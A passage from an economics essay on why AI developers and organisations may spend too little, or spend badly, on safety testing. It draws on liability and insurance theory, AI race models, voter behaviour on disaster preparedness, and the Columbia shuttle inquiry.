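Break-even analysis works here too. If the chance of a $20 billion flaw is 0.1%, the $5 million test is worth buying only if it catches at least 35% of flaws. A hospital that couldn't tell whether the test catches 10% or 80% might do better to spend first on checking the test. It could, for example, plant known flaws in copies of the system and count how many the test finds. This works only if the planted flaws resemble the natural ones.

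When no available test would help, a decision-maker can still delay, restrict the system or add protections that work whether or not the suspected flaw exists. According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies couldn't rule out in 2025 that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and they released the models with additional safeguards. More runs of the same tests might not have settled the question, but the safeguards could reduce the harm even while it was unsettled.

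## Why developers may underspend

The calculations for the triage system include everyone's gains and losses. A developer deciding whether to buy the test may count only its own, so the test can be worth far less to the developer than to society.

Suppose the developer decides whether to deploy the system, and keeps the whole $40 million benefit if it is sound. Society should pay up to $14.2 million for the test. But if the developer bears only 10% of the harm, through compensation and lost business, deploying a flawed system costs it $20 million instead of $200 million. After a failed test the chance of a flaw is 64%, and deploying is still worth

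0.36 × $40 million − 0.64 × $20 million = $1.6 million

to the developer, although society would lose $113.6 million on average. The developer would deploy whatever the result, so the test is worth nothing to it.

If the developer bears a share b of the harm, the test is worth

$16 million × b − $1.8 million

to it, or nothing if that figure is negative. The $1.8 million is the cost of false alarms, which the developer bears in full. The cut-off is a share of 11.25%.

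| Share of the harm the developer bears | Chance of a flaw above which it would not deploy | Value of the test to the developer |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 16.7% | $14.2 million |
| 50% | 28.6% | $6.2 million |
| 20% | 50% | $1.4 million |
| 11.25% | 64% | $0 |
| 10% | 66.7% | $0 |

A developer that bears half the harm would cancel after a failed test but would not pay $10 million to run the test. A developer that bears only 10% of it would ignore the result even if the test were free.

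The developer's decision also depends on its share of the benefit. If patients and hospitals received 90% of the benefit as well as 90% of the harm, the developer would make the same decision as society whatever the test result, but it would pay at most $1.4 million for the test. A developer that bore all the harm and received little of the benefit would be too cautious and might keep a safe system off the market.

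### Harm that developers do not pay for

An externality is a cost that falls on someone other than the decision-maker. Patients may never learn that the triage system ranked them too low. If hospital staff trace only one in five of the resulting deaths to the system, courts can make the developer pay for at most 20% of the harm. People harmed by a criminal who used an AI model may have even less chance of recovering anything from the model's developer, since they never dealt with the company.

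Even a court that traced every death couldn't collect more money than the developer has. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, worked out how this limit affects precautions. Someone with $30,000 will treat a possible $100,000 judgment as if it were a $30,000 one. If x is spending on care, p(x) the probability of an accident, h the harm and y the firm's assets, society wants to minimise

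x + p(x)h,

but a firm that cares only about its average outcome minimises

x + p(x) × min(y, h).

If its assets are a tenth of the harm, the firm stops spending when its last dollar still prevents $10 of harm.

A triage developer with $20 million in assets is therefore in the same position as one that bears 10% of the harm. A developer with $22.5 million or less has no financial reason to act on a failed test, even if the law makes it liable for every death.

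Limited assets also encourage firms to take on projects they should not undertake. Shavell's example is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that builds a nuclear plant that could cause billions of dollars in losses. The utility may spend too little on safety, and perhaps should not build the plant at all.

The liability rule has some effect on how much a developer gains from testing. Under strict liability a firm pays for any harm it causes, while under negligence it pays only if it took too little care. For a developer with $60 million in assets, the triage test is worth $3 million under strict liability. It is worth $4.2 million under negligence if courts treat testing, and cancelling after a failure, as sufficient care, because the developer then owes nothing for harm from flaws the test misses. But because careful firms don't pay for this remaining harm, they may still deploy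 too many risky systems.

A firm that might go bankrupt can take too many precautions as well as too few. Victims cannot later claim money the firm has spent on precautions, which makes precautions cheaper for the firm. *When will judgment proof injurers take too much precaution* concludes that such a firm may overspend on measures that make an accident less likely, but not on measures that limit its size. Once the harm exceeds the firm's assets, victims bear any further increase. So a small AI company might pay for testing before release and neglect the monitoring that would let it withdraw a flawed system quickly.

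The largest developers can pay for ordinary accidents. Mills (2026) reports in *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* that OpenAI and Anthropic are preparing to go public at valuations of several trillion dollars. But if each life is valued at $10 million, a company worth $3 trillion could pay for less than 1% of the harm from a catastrophe that killed one in ten Americans, and nobody would be left to sue it after human extinction. The judgment-proof problem is therefore worst for small firms that can cause ordinary accidents and for any firm that can cause a catastrophe.

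### Buyers who cannot check and rivals who can copy

A developer that bore none of the harm might still test its system if buyers paid more for safer ones. Suppose a hospital bears all the harm and pays what a system is worth to it. The hospital would pay $16 million for an untested triage system and $34.5 million for one that had passed the test. Since 87.5% of systems pass, testing raises the developer's average revenue to $30.2 million, a gain of $14.2 million, which equals the test's value to society.

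A developer selling an AI system to a hospital can recover the cost of safety testing through a higher price only if the hospital can tell a real test result from an invented one. If it can't, it pays the same price for either, and the developer might do better to spend the money on advertising.

Outside evaluators could solve this problem, but only if buyers trust them. Mills describes a "trust gap" caused by close ties between the industry and some evaluators, and by their shared pool of investors and funders. As models' reasoning becomes less visible, even well-equipped buyers have less to examine.

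Developers may also underspend on knowledge that competitors can use. Suppose a better way to test triage systems would cost $10 million to invent and be worth $3 million to each of ten developers. The total benefit would be $30 million, but a developer that paid for it alone would lose $7 million. Keeping the method secret wouldn't help, because the developer would still gain only $3 million. To avoid a loss, it would need to sell the method to others or persuade them to share the cost in advance. Governments also have an incentive to let other countries pay for research on risks they all share.

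### When speed wins the market

Competition can make a delay more expensive for a developer than for society. Suppose testing the triage system takes long enough to give a rival a one-in-four chance of winning the contract. Even if the developer bears all the harm, the test's value to the developer falls from $14.2 million to about $6.7 million. But patients lose nothing if the rival wins with a system that is just as good.

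Economists have studied this pressure with models of a race to build very powerful AI. These models mostly treat assurance and mitigation as a single quantity, so they explain why total safety effort might be too small, but not how much testing developers should pay for.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) presents the early model in this literature. Each of n teams has a capability, drawn at random between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 and 1. The team with the highest capability minus safety builds the AI first. The AI works with probability s, and otherwise it causes a disaster. Teams value a disaster at 0, their own success at 1, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures how much they dislike losing.

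If no team knows anyone's capability, a team that cuts its safety slightly raises its chance of winning by 1/μ for each unit it cuts. Winning instead of losing is worth se. The cost is the added chance of disaster if the team wins, which it does with probability 1/n. Setting se/μ equal to 1/n gives

s = μ / (en),

up to a maximum of 1. With two teams, and both μ and e equal to 1, each chooses a safety level of 0.5, so the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams it is 80%. If the two teams minded losing only half as much, the chance would fall to zero.

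In this model, the chance of disaster with the same two teams rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability, and is also 67% if both capabilities are public. When teams know only their own capability, weaker teams take more risks to compensate. When capabilities are public, the leader takes risks if the second team is close behind.

People behave somewhat like this in experiments. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind chose the unsafe option more often, and participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. That supports the basic mechanism, but the experiment left out the boards, regulators and customers that a company's managers answer to.

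### More firms and more money

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) models a race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. In the model, firms divide scarce resources between speed and safety. When the same total resources are split among more firms, more goes to speed, and AGI becomes more likely to cause a catastrophe.

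When the number of firms exceeds a critical level, they keep racing to build AGI even though its expected value to them is negative. Dziuda explains in the University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This could help explain why company leaders call for regulation while investing billions in the technology they want regulated, since a common rule would free them all from a race that no firm can leave on its own.

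Giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but when there are few firms it can also make AGI safer, because they spend part of the extra resources on safety. A tax on computing power could therefore make AGI less safe if few firms are competing.

Gan, whose earlier model divided one company's compute among research, safety and customers, studies a race among three companies in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026). Each company in the model chooses how much of its compute to use for capability research. The company that finishes first has the best chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any of them destroys the value of all three.

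Let V be the amount by which one more month of delay reduces the accumulated danger. Companies that followed a common rule would accept the delay if V were at least r, the monthly discount rate. A racing company accepts it only if

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π,

where N is the number of companies, π is the prize's share of everything they stand to gain, and κ measures how much a month's lead improves a company's odds. The first term is N times r because each company counts only its own share of the danger it creates. The second is the pull of the prize. In Gan's main case r is 0.25% and the racing threshold is about 8.3%, 33 times as high.

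| Arrangement | Compute for capability research | Length of the dangerous period | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three companies race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize no longer depends on speed | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule that delays completion by at most 12 months | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Common rule with no limit on delay | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

Gan set κ so that racing companies would spend 50% of their compute on research, so the model doesn't independently predict that share. The starting 75% again comes from AI Futures Project's worked example. When Gan starts from 25% instead, the unlimited common rule lowers the risk to about 4%, and the prize explains less of the gap between racing and the common rule. Removing the prize's dependence on speed closes 69% of that gap if Gan makes this change first, and 20% if each company already counts all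 the danger its own research creates.

The common rule is also best for the companies, not for everyone. It leaves out what customers lose by waiting almost six years for better AI and what the public would lose in a catastrophe, so the 0.06% figure is not a recommendation.

Economists disagree about how rivals respond when one company slows down. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues conclude that a convincing commitment to safety should lead competitors to slow down too. In Gan's main case, rivals hardly respond to a small cut. If one company cuts its research to 0.06% of compute, the others reduce theirs only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe falls to 57%. If the prize is smaller, rivals may respond to a small cut by speeding up. An AI company considering a commitment to safety would therefore need to know how much its competitors want to win.

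### When firms can restrain each other

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, reach a more hopeful conclusion by assuming that two firms can watch each other and change how fast they develop capability at any time. Safety knowledge advances at a steady rate g, slower than the firms' top speed of 1. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety knowledge, a disaster can end both firms' profits for good; until then, there is no danger. A firm's profits grow at rate α with its own capability and shrink at rate β with its rival's.

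If both firms slow to the pace of safety, each gives up profit growth of

(1 − g)(α − β).

A firm that slows down alone gives up more, (1 − g)α. Fudenberg and Koh compare the danger of racing, expressed as a constant rate of disaster, with these two amounts. If the danger is below the lower amount, firms can't sustain permanent restraint. If it is above the higher amount, restraint is still an equilibrium but unconditional racing isn't, because a firm would gain by departing from it. In between, either racing or restraint can last, depending on what each firm expects of the other.

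In one example, α is 2, β is 1 and g is 0.5, so the two amounts are 0.5 and 1, and the danger of racing is 0.9. Both firms would be better off if both went slowly. But if one firm never slows down, the other would earn only about 1.5% less by going slowly until its rival catches up than by racing, so it races too.

Hidden progress makes restraint harder. A firm that can develop a model in secret for some months before releasing it can build a larger lead before its rival reacts. At intermediate levels of danger, restraint lasts only if this period of secrecy is short enough.

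This seems to contradict Armstrong and colleagues, who found that teams are safest when they know nothing about anyone's capabilities. But their teams choose a safety level only once, so they can use information only to judge when a risk might be worth taking. Firms in the newer model keep observing each other and can respond when a rival speeds up. This is closer to how AI companies behave, since they release models every few months and follow each other's results. It also strengthens Lifland's case for audited disclosures, which would let competitors see that a company is keeping to a slower pace.

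### When competition pays for safety

Competition can also raise safety spending, because customers may leave a firm whose products cause accidents. Tsoy studies a market in which one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms. These firms might be travel agencies whose chatbots sometimes give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. The agencies, rather than the provider, bear the losses from the resulting damage to their reputations.

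Each firm invests in safety both to avoid accidents and to take business from its rivals through lower costs. Because the business one firm gains is lost by another, the firms together invest more than would maximise the industry's profits. Under Tsoy's formulas, with five firms, moderately similar products and a β of 1, the level of safety training is about 53% higher than the level that would maximise those profits.

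That may still be too little for society. In the same example, it is about 3% below the level that maximises the sum of profits and consumers' benefits. Even that benchmark doesn't directly count the harm accidents do to consumers. Tsoy also leaves out catastrophes, which would hurt people who bought nothing from the firms.

The provider has weaker incentives because its safety training helps every agency, but it receives only part of the gain, through the access fees it negotiates. Suppose it has half the bargaining power, charges by subscription, and must collect four times as much data to double the benefit to each agency. It then collects a quarter of the data that would be best for the industry. As long as the agencies invest too, they make up the difference, so effort is wasted but safety does not fall. If they rely entirely on the provider, its decision sets the level of safety for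 all of them.

Business customers can also insist on evidence of safety. Suppose a triage developer bears none of the harm its system causes and would make a $10 million profit on a sale, but the hospital refuses any system that hasn't passed an independent test. The test is worth up to $8.75 million to the developer. The hospital's demand replaces the missing liability, provided the hospital cares about patients and can check the result.

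Companies spend on safety even when no law requires it. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated plans for managing the risks of advanced AI in 2025, and most of these plans were voluntary. OpenAI slowed its work on Astra under its own rules. Reputation may be part of the reason, since a single case can attract wide attention. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes parents who spoke publicly about their son's death after finding that he had told a chatbot about his suicidal plans.

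These pressures work best when harm is visible and people can connect it to a product. They are weaker when harm is spread thinly, falls on strangers or has never happened before. Developers also face strong commercial pressure to move quickly. Mills cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend more than $7 trillion on expanding AI over five years, and developers will have to earn a return on that money. Developers may therefore spend enough on preventing embarrassing errors but too little on preventing catastrophes.

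### Making developers pay

Liability addresses harm to other people directly. If a change in the law raised the triage developer's share of the harm from 10% to 50%, the value of the test to the developer would rise from zero to $6.2 million. If courts could trace only one death in five to the system, they could restore the full incentive by charging five times the harm in each case they did trace. But a small developer might be unable to pay that much, and lawsuits would come only after the deaths.

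Shavell suggests extending liability to parties that have more money and some control over the firm, such as a parent company. Criminal penalties can also deter managers whose firm has few assets to lose, though imprisonment is costly for society. Neither measure would do much to deter a firm from risking a catastrophe that would leave the courts unable to function.

Compulsory insurance addresses the shortage of assets. *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance* (Shavell, 2005) gives the example of someone with $100,000 who has a 1% chance of causing $1 million of harm. Without insurance, that person expects to pay $1,000 on average. A policy covering $500,000 costs $5,000, so the person bears more of the expected harm. If the insurer can observe precautions and price them, lowering the chance of harm by 0.1 percentage points saves $500 in premiums, compared with $100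 in expected losses for someone without insurance.

If the triage system were untested, a policy covering the full $200 million would cost $20 million. The premium should fall to about $4.6 million if the system passes the test and rise to $128 million if it fails. With those premiums, the test would be worth $14.2 million to the developer, the same as its value to society. But if the insurer charged $20 million whatever the result, the test would be worth nothing to the developer, who could deploy a failed system without paying more.

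Insurance can worsen underspending if insurers can't judge how safe a system is. A fully insured firm has no reason to take precautions its insurer can't see, and paying the premium leaves it with less money to lose. To judge an AI system's safety, an insurer would need tests that predict accidents, which insurers often lack. A single flaw could also lead every hospital using the same system to claim at once, and the insurer might be unable to pay.

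Governments could instead require developers to hold a minimum amount of assets. This keeps the incentive to be careful, but it also excludes firms that could pay for their expected harm but not for the worst case. For example, an accident at a chemical plant might cause several million dollars of damage, even though the plant's expected harm is only $100,000. A rule requiring $2 million in assets could shut out an owner who would willingly pay the $100,000.

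An anonymous expert quoted in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* proposes that AI developers form a mutual insurer, which they would own together and use to police each other, share safety research and set minimum standards. Members would know more about AI than an ordinary insurer, and would want to avoid paying for a careless member's accident. But they would also share an interest in keeping the standards cheap to meet, especially where the harm would fall on outsiders.

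### Setting standards and paying for research

A minimum standard works even if a developer has no assets and buyers know nothing about safety. But as well as requiring a test, it must either forbid deploying a system that fails or let a regulator decide whether to deploy it. If the law required only the test, a triage developer that bears 10% of the harm would still deploy after a failure, so the test would add to its costs without saving anyone.

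Regulators also have to know which precautions to require. Shavell warns that regulation alone leaves a firm too willing to take on risky activities, because a firm that meets the standard doesn't pay for the harm that remains. Bengio and colleagues report that a few jurisdictions have begun to turn some voluntary practices into law.

In Tsoy's model of the market, safety standards never reduce investment in safety, whether they apply to the AI provider or to the firms that use its AI. Very strict standards can make the business unprofitable, so the provider leaves or firms stop using AI. Higher fines for accidents raise safety investment and lower profits. These results assume that regulators enforce the rules perfectly.

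Racing between companies can undo part of a safety standard's benefit. Gan examines a rule that forces every company to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%. Racing companies respond by raising capability research from 50% to 75% of compute, so the chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to about 54%, a smaller drop than if their speed had stayed the same.

Public funding suits knowledge that many developers can use. In the earlier example, a government could pay $10 million to develop the better triage test and give it to all ten developers, for a total benefit of $30 million. In the market Tsoy describes, the government could subsidise the provider's safety work and recover some of the money by taxing the firms that benefit.

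In Fudenberg and Koh's model, faster safety research also makes it easier for firms to keep holding back, because they give up less growth by waiting for it. But if danger rises steadily with the gap between capability and safety, firms may still race even when safety advances almost as fast as they can advance capability.

Governments could also build AI themselves. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that a cautious public project can sometimes improve the outcome, partly by encouraging private competitors to be more careful. But a public project that tried to win the race would add another competitor.

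### Agreements and the antitrust problem

When developers underspend because they are racing each other, they need a rule that binds them all. In late September 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia and five AI developers (OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. According to Gan, each company promised to set up internal controls, a team that checks them, an outside auditor or evaluator, and a board committee to oversee the results. The accord is voluntary and has no penalties.

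Gan's model suggests that the accord won't slow the race, because it doesn't limit how fast companies develop AI. The accord's audits could still reduce the danger by finding faults that companies then repair. The model doesn't measure how well such audits work, so it can't show how large that benefit would be.

Gan also considers a case in which every company publishes its capability advances immediately. No company could then get ahead, and each company's research would add to a danger they all faced equally, so in the model they would slow to the same pace as under a common rule. In practice, companies would have strong reasons to publish late or keep their best work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published.

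Competitors that agree to slow down may also break antitrust law, which exists partly to stop firms from restricting output together. On September 18, 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, alleging that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown, according to the Associated Press. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow exemption for safety talks. Sam Altman of OpenAI had said that safety work did not need to wait for one.

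The lawsuit could discourage companies from cooperating even if it fails, since their lawyers may advise them to avoid the subject. The concern behind antitrust law is reasonable, because a limit on research could protect the largest developers from new competitors, and a promise to slow down for safety could hide an agreement to keep prices high.

American law allows some cooperation between companies. According to Justice Department guidance that Gan cites, courts weigh the effects of qualifying joint research and standard-setting instead of treating them as automatically illegal. Companies could probably defend a shared testing standard more easily than a shared limit on speed. In Gan's model, however, the limit on speed removes most of the danger, so developers may need a government to impose it.

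## How organisations and governments misjudge safety spending

A developer could spend the wrong amount on assurance even if it paid for all the harm its systems caused and faced no competitive pressure. Its managers would still have to judge the benefit of the spending, and people often judge this badly when the benefit is that harm doesn't happen.

### Why prevention earns little credit

The triage test was worth $14.2 million in advance, but to a hospital manager looking back a year later, it will nearly always look like a waste of money or a failure. There is an 85.5% chance that the system was sound and passed, in which case the hospital would have been fine without the test. There is a 12.5% chance that the system failed and the hospital cancelled it. No patients died, but the manager can't identify the 20 who might have. Some colleagues will suspect a false alarm that cost $40 million,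 and in 36% of these cases they will be right. In the remaining 2% of cases, the test missed a flaw and patients died, which is the only outcome people are likely to notice.

Governments have a similar problem with natural disasters, where researchers can measure the result. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) combined county results from the five US presidential elections from 1988 to 2004 with records of disaster damage and federal spending. It separated relief, such as payments to farmers for lost crops, from preparedness, such as flood protection and earthquake planning. From 1985 to 2004, the government spent an average of $3.05 billion a year on relief and $195 million on preparedness.

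They then estimated how each kind of spending affected the vote for the president's party. Their regression controlled for disaster damage, the party's previous vote in the county, lasting differences between counties and nationwide effects in each election. Raising relief in a county from $1 to $10 per person gained the party about 0.77 percentage points, or roughly $27,000 of relief per extra vote. Preparedness spending had no detectable effect on the vote.

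It did reduce damage. Healy and Malhotra estimated that 1% more preparedness spending over two election cycles cut damage in the next cycle by 0.105%. Damage averaged $47.0 billion per cycle, and preparedness spending over the previous two cycles averaged $670 million, so an extra dollar prevented

0.105 × $47.0 billion / $670 million = $7.37

of damage in a single cycle. Counting later years as well, with 4% interest and 6% annual wear, they put the benefit at about $15.

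The 0.105 is an elasticity of loss, so the rule for checking a budget applies and gives a best level of 0.105 × $47.0 billion, or $4.9 billion, about seven times what the government had spent. That is too far outside the data to use as a budget, and Healy and Malhotra warn that the next projects would probably do less good than those already funded. Their estimate is also imprecise: its standard error gives a 95% range of roughly $1.60 to $13 for the damage prevented per dollar in one cycle. Even the low end is above a dollar, so if the regression isolated the effect of the spending, the government was probably spending too little.

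Hidden benefits are only one possible reason voters ignored preparedness. Healy and Malhotra found that voters also ignored projects that began and ended within one presidential term, so confusion about which president deserved credit was probably not the main reason. Voters rewarded relief only when it went directly to individuals, not when it paid for shared needs such as clearing debris. Debris clearing is easy to see, so visibility can't be the whole explanation. Voters seem to reward help they receive personally. Only 0.4% of preparedness money went to individuals, too little to show whether voters would have rewarded that too.

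AI assurance has both disadvantages, since its benefits are hard to see and are spread thinly over everyone the system affects.

Spending on disaster preparedness can win voters' support. Route Fifty's *Why People Resist Disaster Preparedness Spending* (2021) describes a study of American voters which concludes that people oppose such spending because they lack information about its benefits, rather than because they lack experience of disasters. In the late 1990s the US disaster agency gave 57 communities $500,000 or $1 million each for projects planned with local businesses and leaders. The president's party did slightly better in these communities' counties in 2000 than elsewhere, though Healy and Malhotra could not rule out other causes.

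Support for safety spending can also fade quickly. In late 2006, a year after Hurricane Katrina, 30% of New Orleans residents put repairing the levees, pumps and floodwalls among their top two priorities for rebuilding. By mid-2008, only 2% named hurricane protection as their top concern. The second question was narrower, which explains some of the fall but probably not most of it.

### Risks people read about and risks they live with

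People also treat a rare event differently depending on how they learned about it. Hertwig, Barron and colleagues (2004), in *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice*, gave 100 students choices between pairs of gambles. Half read the possible outcomes and their probabilities. The other half saw two unlabelled buttons and could press each as often as they liked to sample its outcomes before choosing one for real money.

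| Choice | Better option on average | Chose it after reading the odds | Chose it after sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lose 3 points for certain, or take a 10% chance of losing 32 | The certain loss | 64% | 28% |
| Gain 3 points for certain, or take an 80% chance of gaining 4 | The gamble | 36% | 88% |

The first choice resembles insurance, because a small certain payment removes the chance of a large loss. Most students who read the odds chose to pay, and most who sampled did not. In the second choice, the gamble's less likely outcome is gaining nothing, which has a 20% chance. Most students who had read about this outcome turned the gamble down, although it was worth more on average. Hertwig and colleagues conclude that people give rare events too much weight when they read about them and too little when they learn from experience.

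One cause is that people sample too little. The students typically pressed each button about seven times, which leaves a 48% chance of never seeing an outcome that comes up one time in ten. In the first choice, 12 of the 25 students who sampled saw the large loss less often than its true odds would suggest, and all 12 took the gamble, compared with six of the other 13.

Students also gave more weight to recent results. The second half of a student's samples predicted 75% of final choices, while the first half predicted only 59%. A rare event is unlikely to have happened recently, so even people who have seen one may discount it.

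Researchers disagree about how much of the tendency to underweight rare events is psychological. *Underweighting Rare Events in Experience Based Decisions* (Barron and Ursino, 2013) describes an objection by Fox and Hadar, who attribute the tendency to sampling error. On their view, people may correctly weigh what they have seen but have seen too little. A longer record would then correct the mistake, but people who discount old events might ignore the longer record too.

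The students were also playing for cents, and the rarest outcome had a probability of 2.5%. Safety engineers worry about much rarer events, which people are even less likely to see in a small sample.

Flood insurance shows a similar pattern with more at stake. Healy and Malhotra cite figures that only 20% to 27% of American households in high-risk flood areas had it between 1992 and 1997. Most years pass without a flood, so the premium may seem wasted. But some households may have expected the government to pay for their losses, which could have made going without insurance reasonable for them.

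AI developers are mostly in the position of the students who sampled, because they use their models every day and see no catastrophe. The same is true of a hospital that has used the triage system on 1,000 patients and seen no deaths from it. If the flaw kills one patient in 5,000, 82% of flawed systems would have killed nobody by then. A clean record should therefore lower the chance of a flaw only from 10% to 8.3%, but staff who worked through those cases may find it far more reassuring.

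The public knows about AI catastrophes mainly from descriptions, so it may give them too much weight. People have their own experience of everyday errors, such as a chatbot's wrong answer. The comparison with the experiment is loose because its students read exact odds, and nobody can give exact odds for an AI catastrophe. Someone who worries a great deal about extinction may be overweighting a small probability or may believe the probability is high.

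### Why testing loses out within a project

Testing often comes near the end of a project, so earlier delays cut into it. Suppose a developer plans nine months to build a system and three to test it, with a fixed release date. If building takes two months longer than planned, only one month is left for testing, so an overrun of about 22% in building cuts testing time by about 67%.

A test that finds a problem delays the release further. The manager responsible for the release date faces that delay at once, while the benefit is avoiding an accident that might never have happened. Shorter release cycles leave less room to absorb the delay. In a 2026 memo announcing a reorganisation, OpenAI acknowledged that demands on safety were rising as it trained models more often and released them faster, according to aidatumpoint's *The Safety Function Gets a New Boss*.

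The loss of the space shuttle Columbia shows how these pressures can work together. Columbia broke up on its return to Earth on 1 February 2003, killing all seven astronauts. During the launch, insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and struck the left wing. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board (2003) used emails, minutes and interviews to trace how NASA had handled the danger.

The shuttle's design rules did not allow the tank to shed debris, but debris had damaged the shuttle on every flight. As flights kept landing safely, managers came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem rather than a threat to the crew. In October 2002, a large piece of foam broke off the same part of the tank as the piece that later hit Columbia. Managers cleared the next flight partly because foam had caused no dangerous damage in 112 flights, including three on which they knew this part had shed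 foam.

That record was much weaker evidence than it sounded. By the rule of three, 112 flights without dangerous damage can rule out only a risk above about one in 37 per flight. For foam from that part of the tank, three safe landings can't rule out a 60% chance of disaster. Managers asked engineers to find the cause, but the deadline they set fell after the next launch, and they then let it slip until after Columbia's flight.

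NASA was trying to launch a section of the International Space Station by 19 February 2004, which required ten flights in less than 16 months. Headquarters sent managers a screen saver that counted down to the date. By December 2002 the programme had used up its spare time and was skipping or deferring some tests that it had previously called requirements. Senior managers denied that there was undue pressure, but the workforce disagreed, and the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found the workforce more convincing.

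The shuttle program was also short of money. *Why The Accident Occurred* (2003), the part of the Board's report on underlying causes, describes how the shuttle budget had lost 40% of its purchasing power over a decade and how NASA had handed some safety oversight to contractors.

After the foam hit Columbia, engineers made three separate requests for organisations outside NASA to photograph the wing, but never got the pictures. Managers wanted proof that the strike was dangerous before they would ask for pictures, but engineers needed the pictures to find out whether it was. This reversed the usual burden of proof, under which engineers have to show that a flight is safe. Safety staff attended the meetings but rarely challenged what they heard.

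Managers undervalued the pictures partly because they had not looked for ways to act on them. They assumed that nobody could do anything about serious damage in orbit, which would have made the pictures useless, but the Board described a rescue and a repair that might have brought the crew home.

The inquiry is good evidence of how an organisation can come to neglect a warning, but not of how often this happens. Investigators study disasters much more closely than cases in which managers dismissed a warning and were right, or delayed a launch over a harmless fault. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020) also found production pressure in the case of the Boeing 737 MAX, whose two crashes killed 346 people. Adding this case does not remove the bias, because the committee too was investigating a known disaster.

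The space shuttle programme offers slight evidence that attention to safety fades as an accident recedes. In December 1988, soon after flights resumed following the loss of Challenger, debris hit the shuttle Atlantis, and Mission Control had the crew inspect the damage with a camera the next day. Fourteen years later, managers declined to have Columbia's crew do the same. The difference may also be because Atlantis carried a robotic arm for the camera and Columbia did not.

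### Too much money for some risks

The errors described so far mostly lead to too little prevention, but people can also pay far too much for it. *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness* (Tengs et al., 1995) collected published economic analyses of 587 ways to prevent early deaths in the United States, adjusted the estimates where possible to make them comparable, and expressed each as a net cost per year of life saved.

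| Type of measure | Median cost per year of life saved |
|---|---|
| Medical care | $19,000 |
| Injury reduction | $48,000 |
| Control of toxic substances | $2,800,000 |
| All 587 measures | $42,000 |

Some measures saved more money than they cost, while others cost more than $10 billion per year of life saved. If the life of someone with 40 years left is valued at $10 million, each year is worth $250,000. The median toxin control cost 11 times that, so it would fail a cost-benefit test even with a disproportion factor of 10. The toxin controls' costs are in early 1990s prices, so adjusting for inflation would widen the gap.

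Money is wasted when someone buys expensive safety measures while leaving cheaper ones undone. A list of prices can't prove that this happened, because it may include measures that nobody adopted. A follow-up study of 185 measures gives an example of actual spending. According to the think tank NCPA, Americans were paying $2.8 million a year to control radioactive emissions from phosphorus plants, which would save at most one life every decade. That is at least $28 million per life, about twice the value the US Department of Transportation currently places on a life, even before adjusting for inflation.

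Fear can also move money from one risk to another. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, federal spending on preparing for natural disasters fell from $1.59 per person in the 2000 election cycle to $0.53 in the 2004 cycle. Healy and Malhotra attribute the fall to priorities shifting towards terrorism. Including new grants to fire departments brings the 2004 figure to $3.55. Those grants were mostly aimed at terrorism, though some of the departments' new equipment would also have been useful in natural disasters. Healy and Malhotra also suggest that airline security may have received too much attention, partly because voters can see it, but they did not measure its costs and benefits.

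Organisations can substitute a visible safety check for a useful one. Before the shuttle flight that preceded Columbia's final one, NASA's safety office estimated a 99% chance that a part of the tank that had shed foam would not do so again. The accident investigation board later found that this part had shed foam on about 10% of flights, and called the calculation "sleight-of-hand". Managers had the estimate and a signed certificate of flight readiness, but no engineering analysis that justified either.

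The triage hospital could make the same mistake. Suppose it can afford only one of two checks, each with a 5% false alarm rate. The first gives the hospital a certificate to display in the waiting room but catches 10% of flaws, so it is worth $0.2 million. The second catches 80% and is worth $14.2 million, but patients will never hear of it. A manager who wants credit for safety may choose the first check.

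The evidence for misallocation is therefore stronger than the evidence for a general shortfall in safety spending. Americans paid at least $28 million per life saved at the phosphorus plants, while their government spent little on disaster preparedness that returned several times its cost. Spending more would not correct this if the same people divided the money in the same way.

Reallocating a safety budget can reduce risk even when the total stays the same. In 1990, the risk analysts Elisabeth Paté-Cornell and Paul Fischbeck estimated that about 15% of the space shuttle's tiled area accounted for 85% of the risk from failures of its heat-resistant tiles. NASA could have used this estimate to focus protection on those areas, but the Columbia Accident Investigation Board thought it never fully did. Doing so might not have saved Columbia, because the fatal hole was in a panel on the wing's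 edge rather than in the tiles.

An AI developer could look for similar differences among its own tests by recording what each one costs, what it finds and whether the result changes a decision. If one test has cost $5 million without affecting any release, and another has stopped two dangerous releases for $200,000, the developer has reason to review how it divides its budget before asking for a bigger one. But it should not drop the first test on that record alone, because a test for a rare flaw may find nothing for years and still be worth the money.
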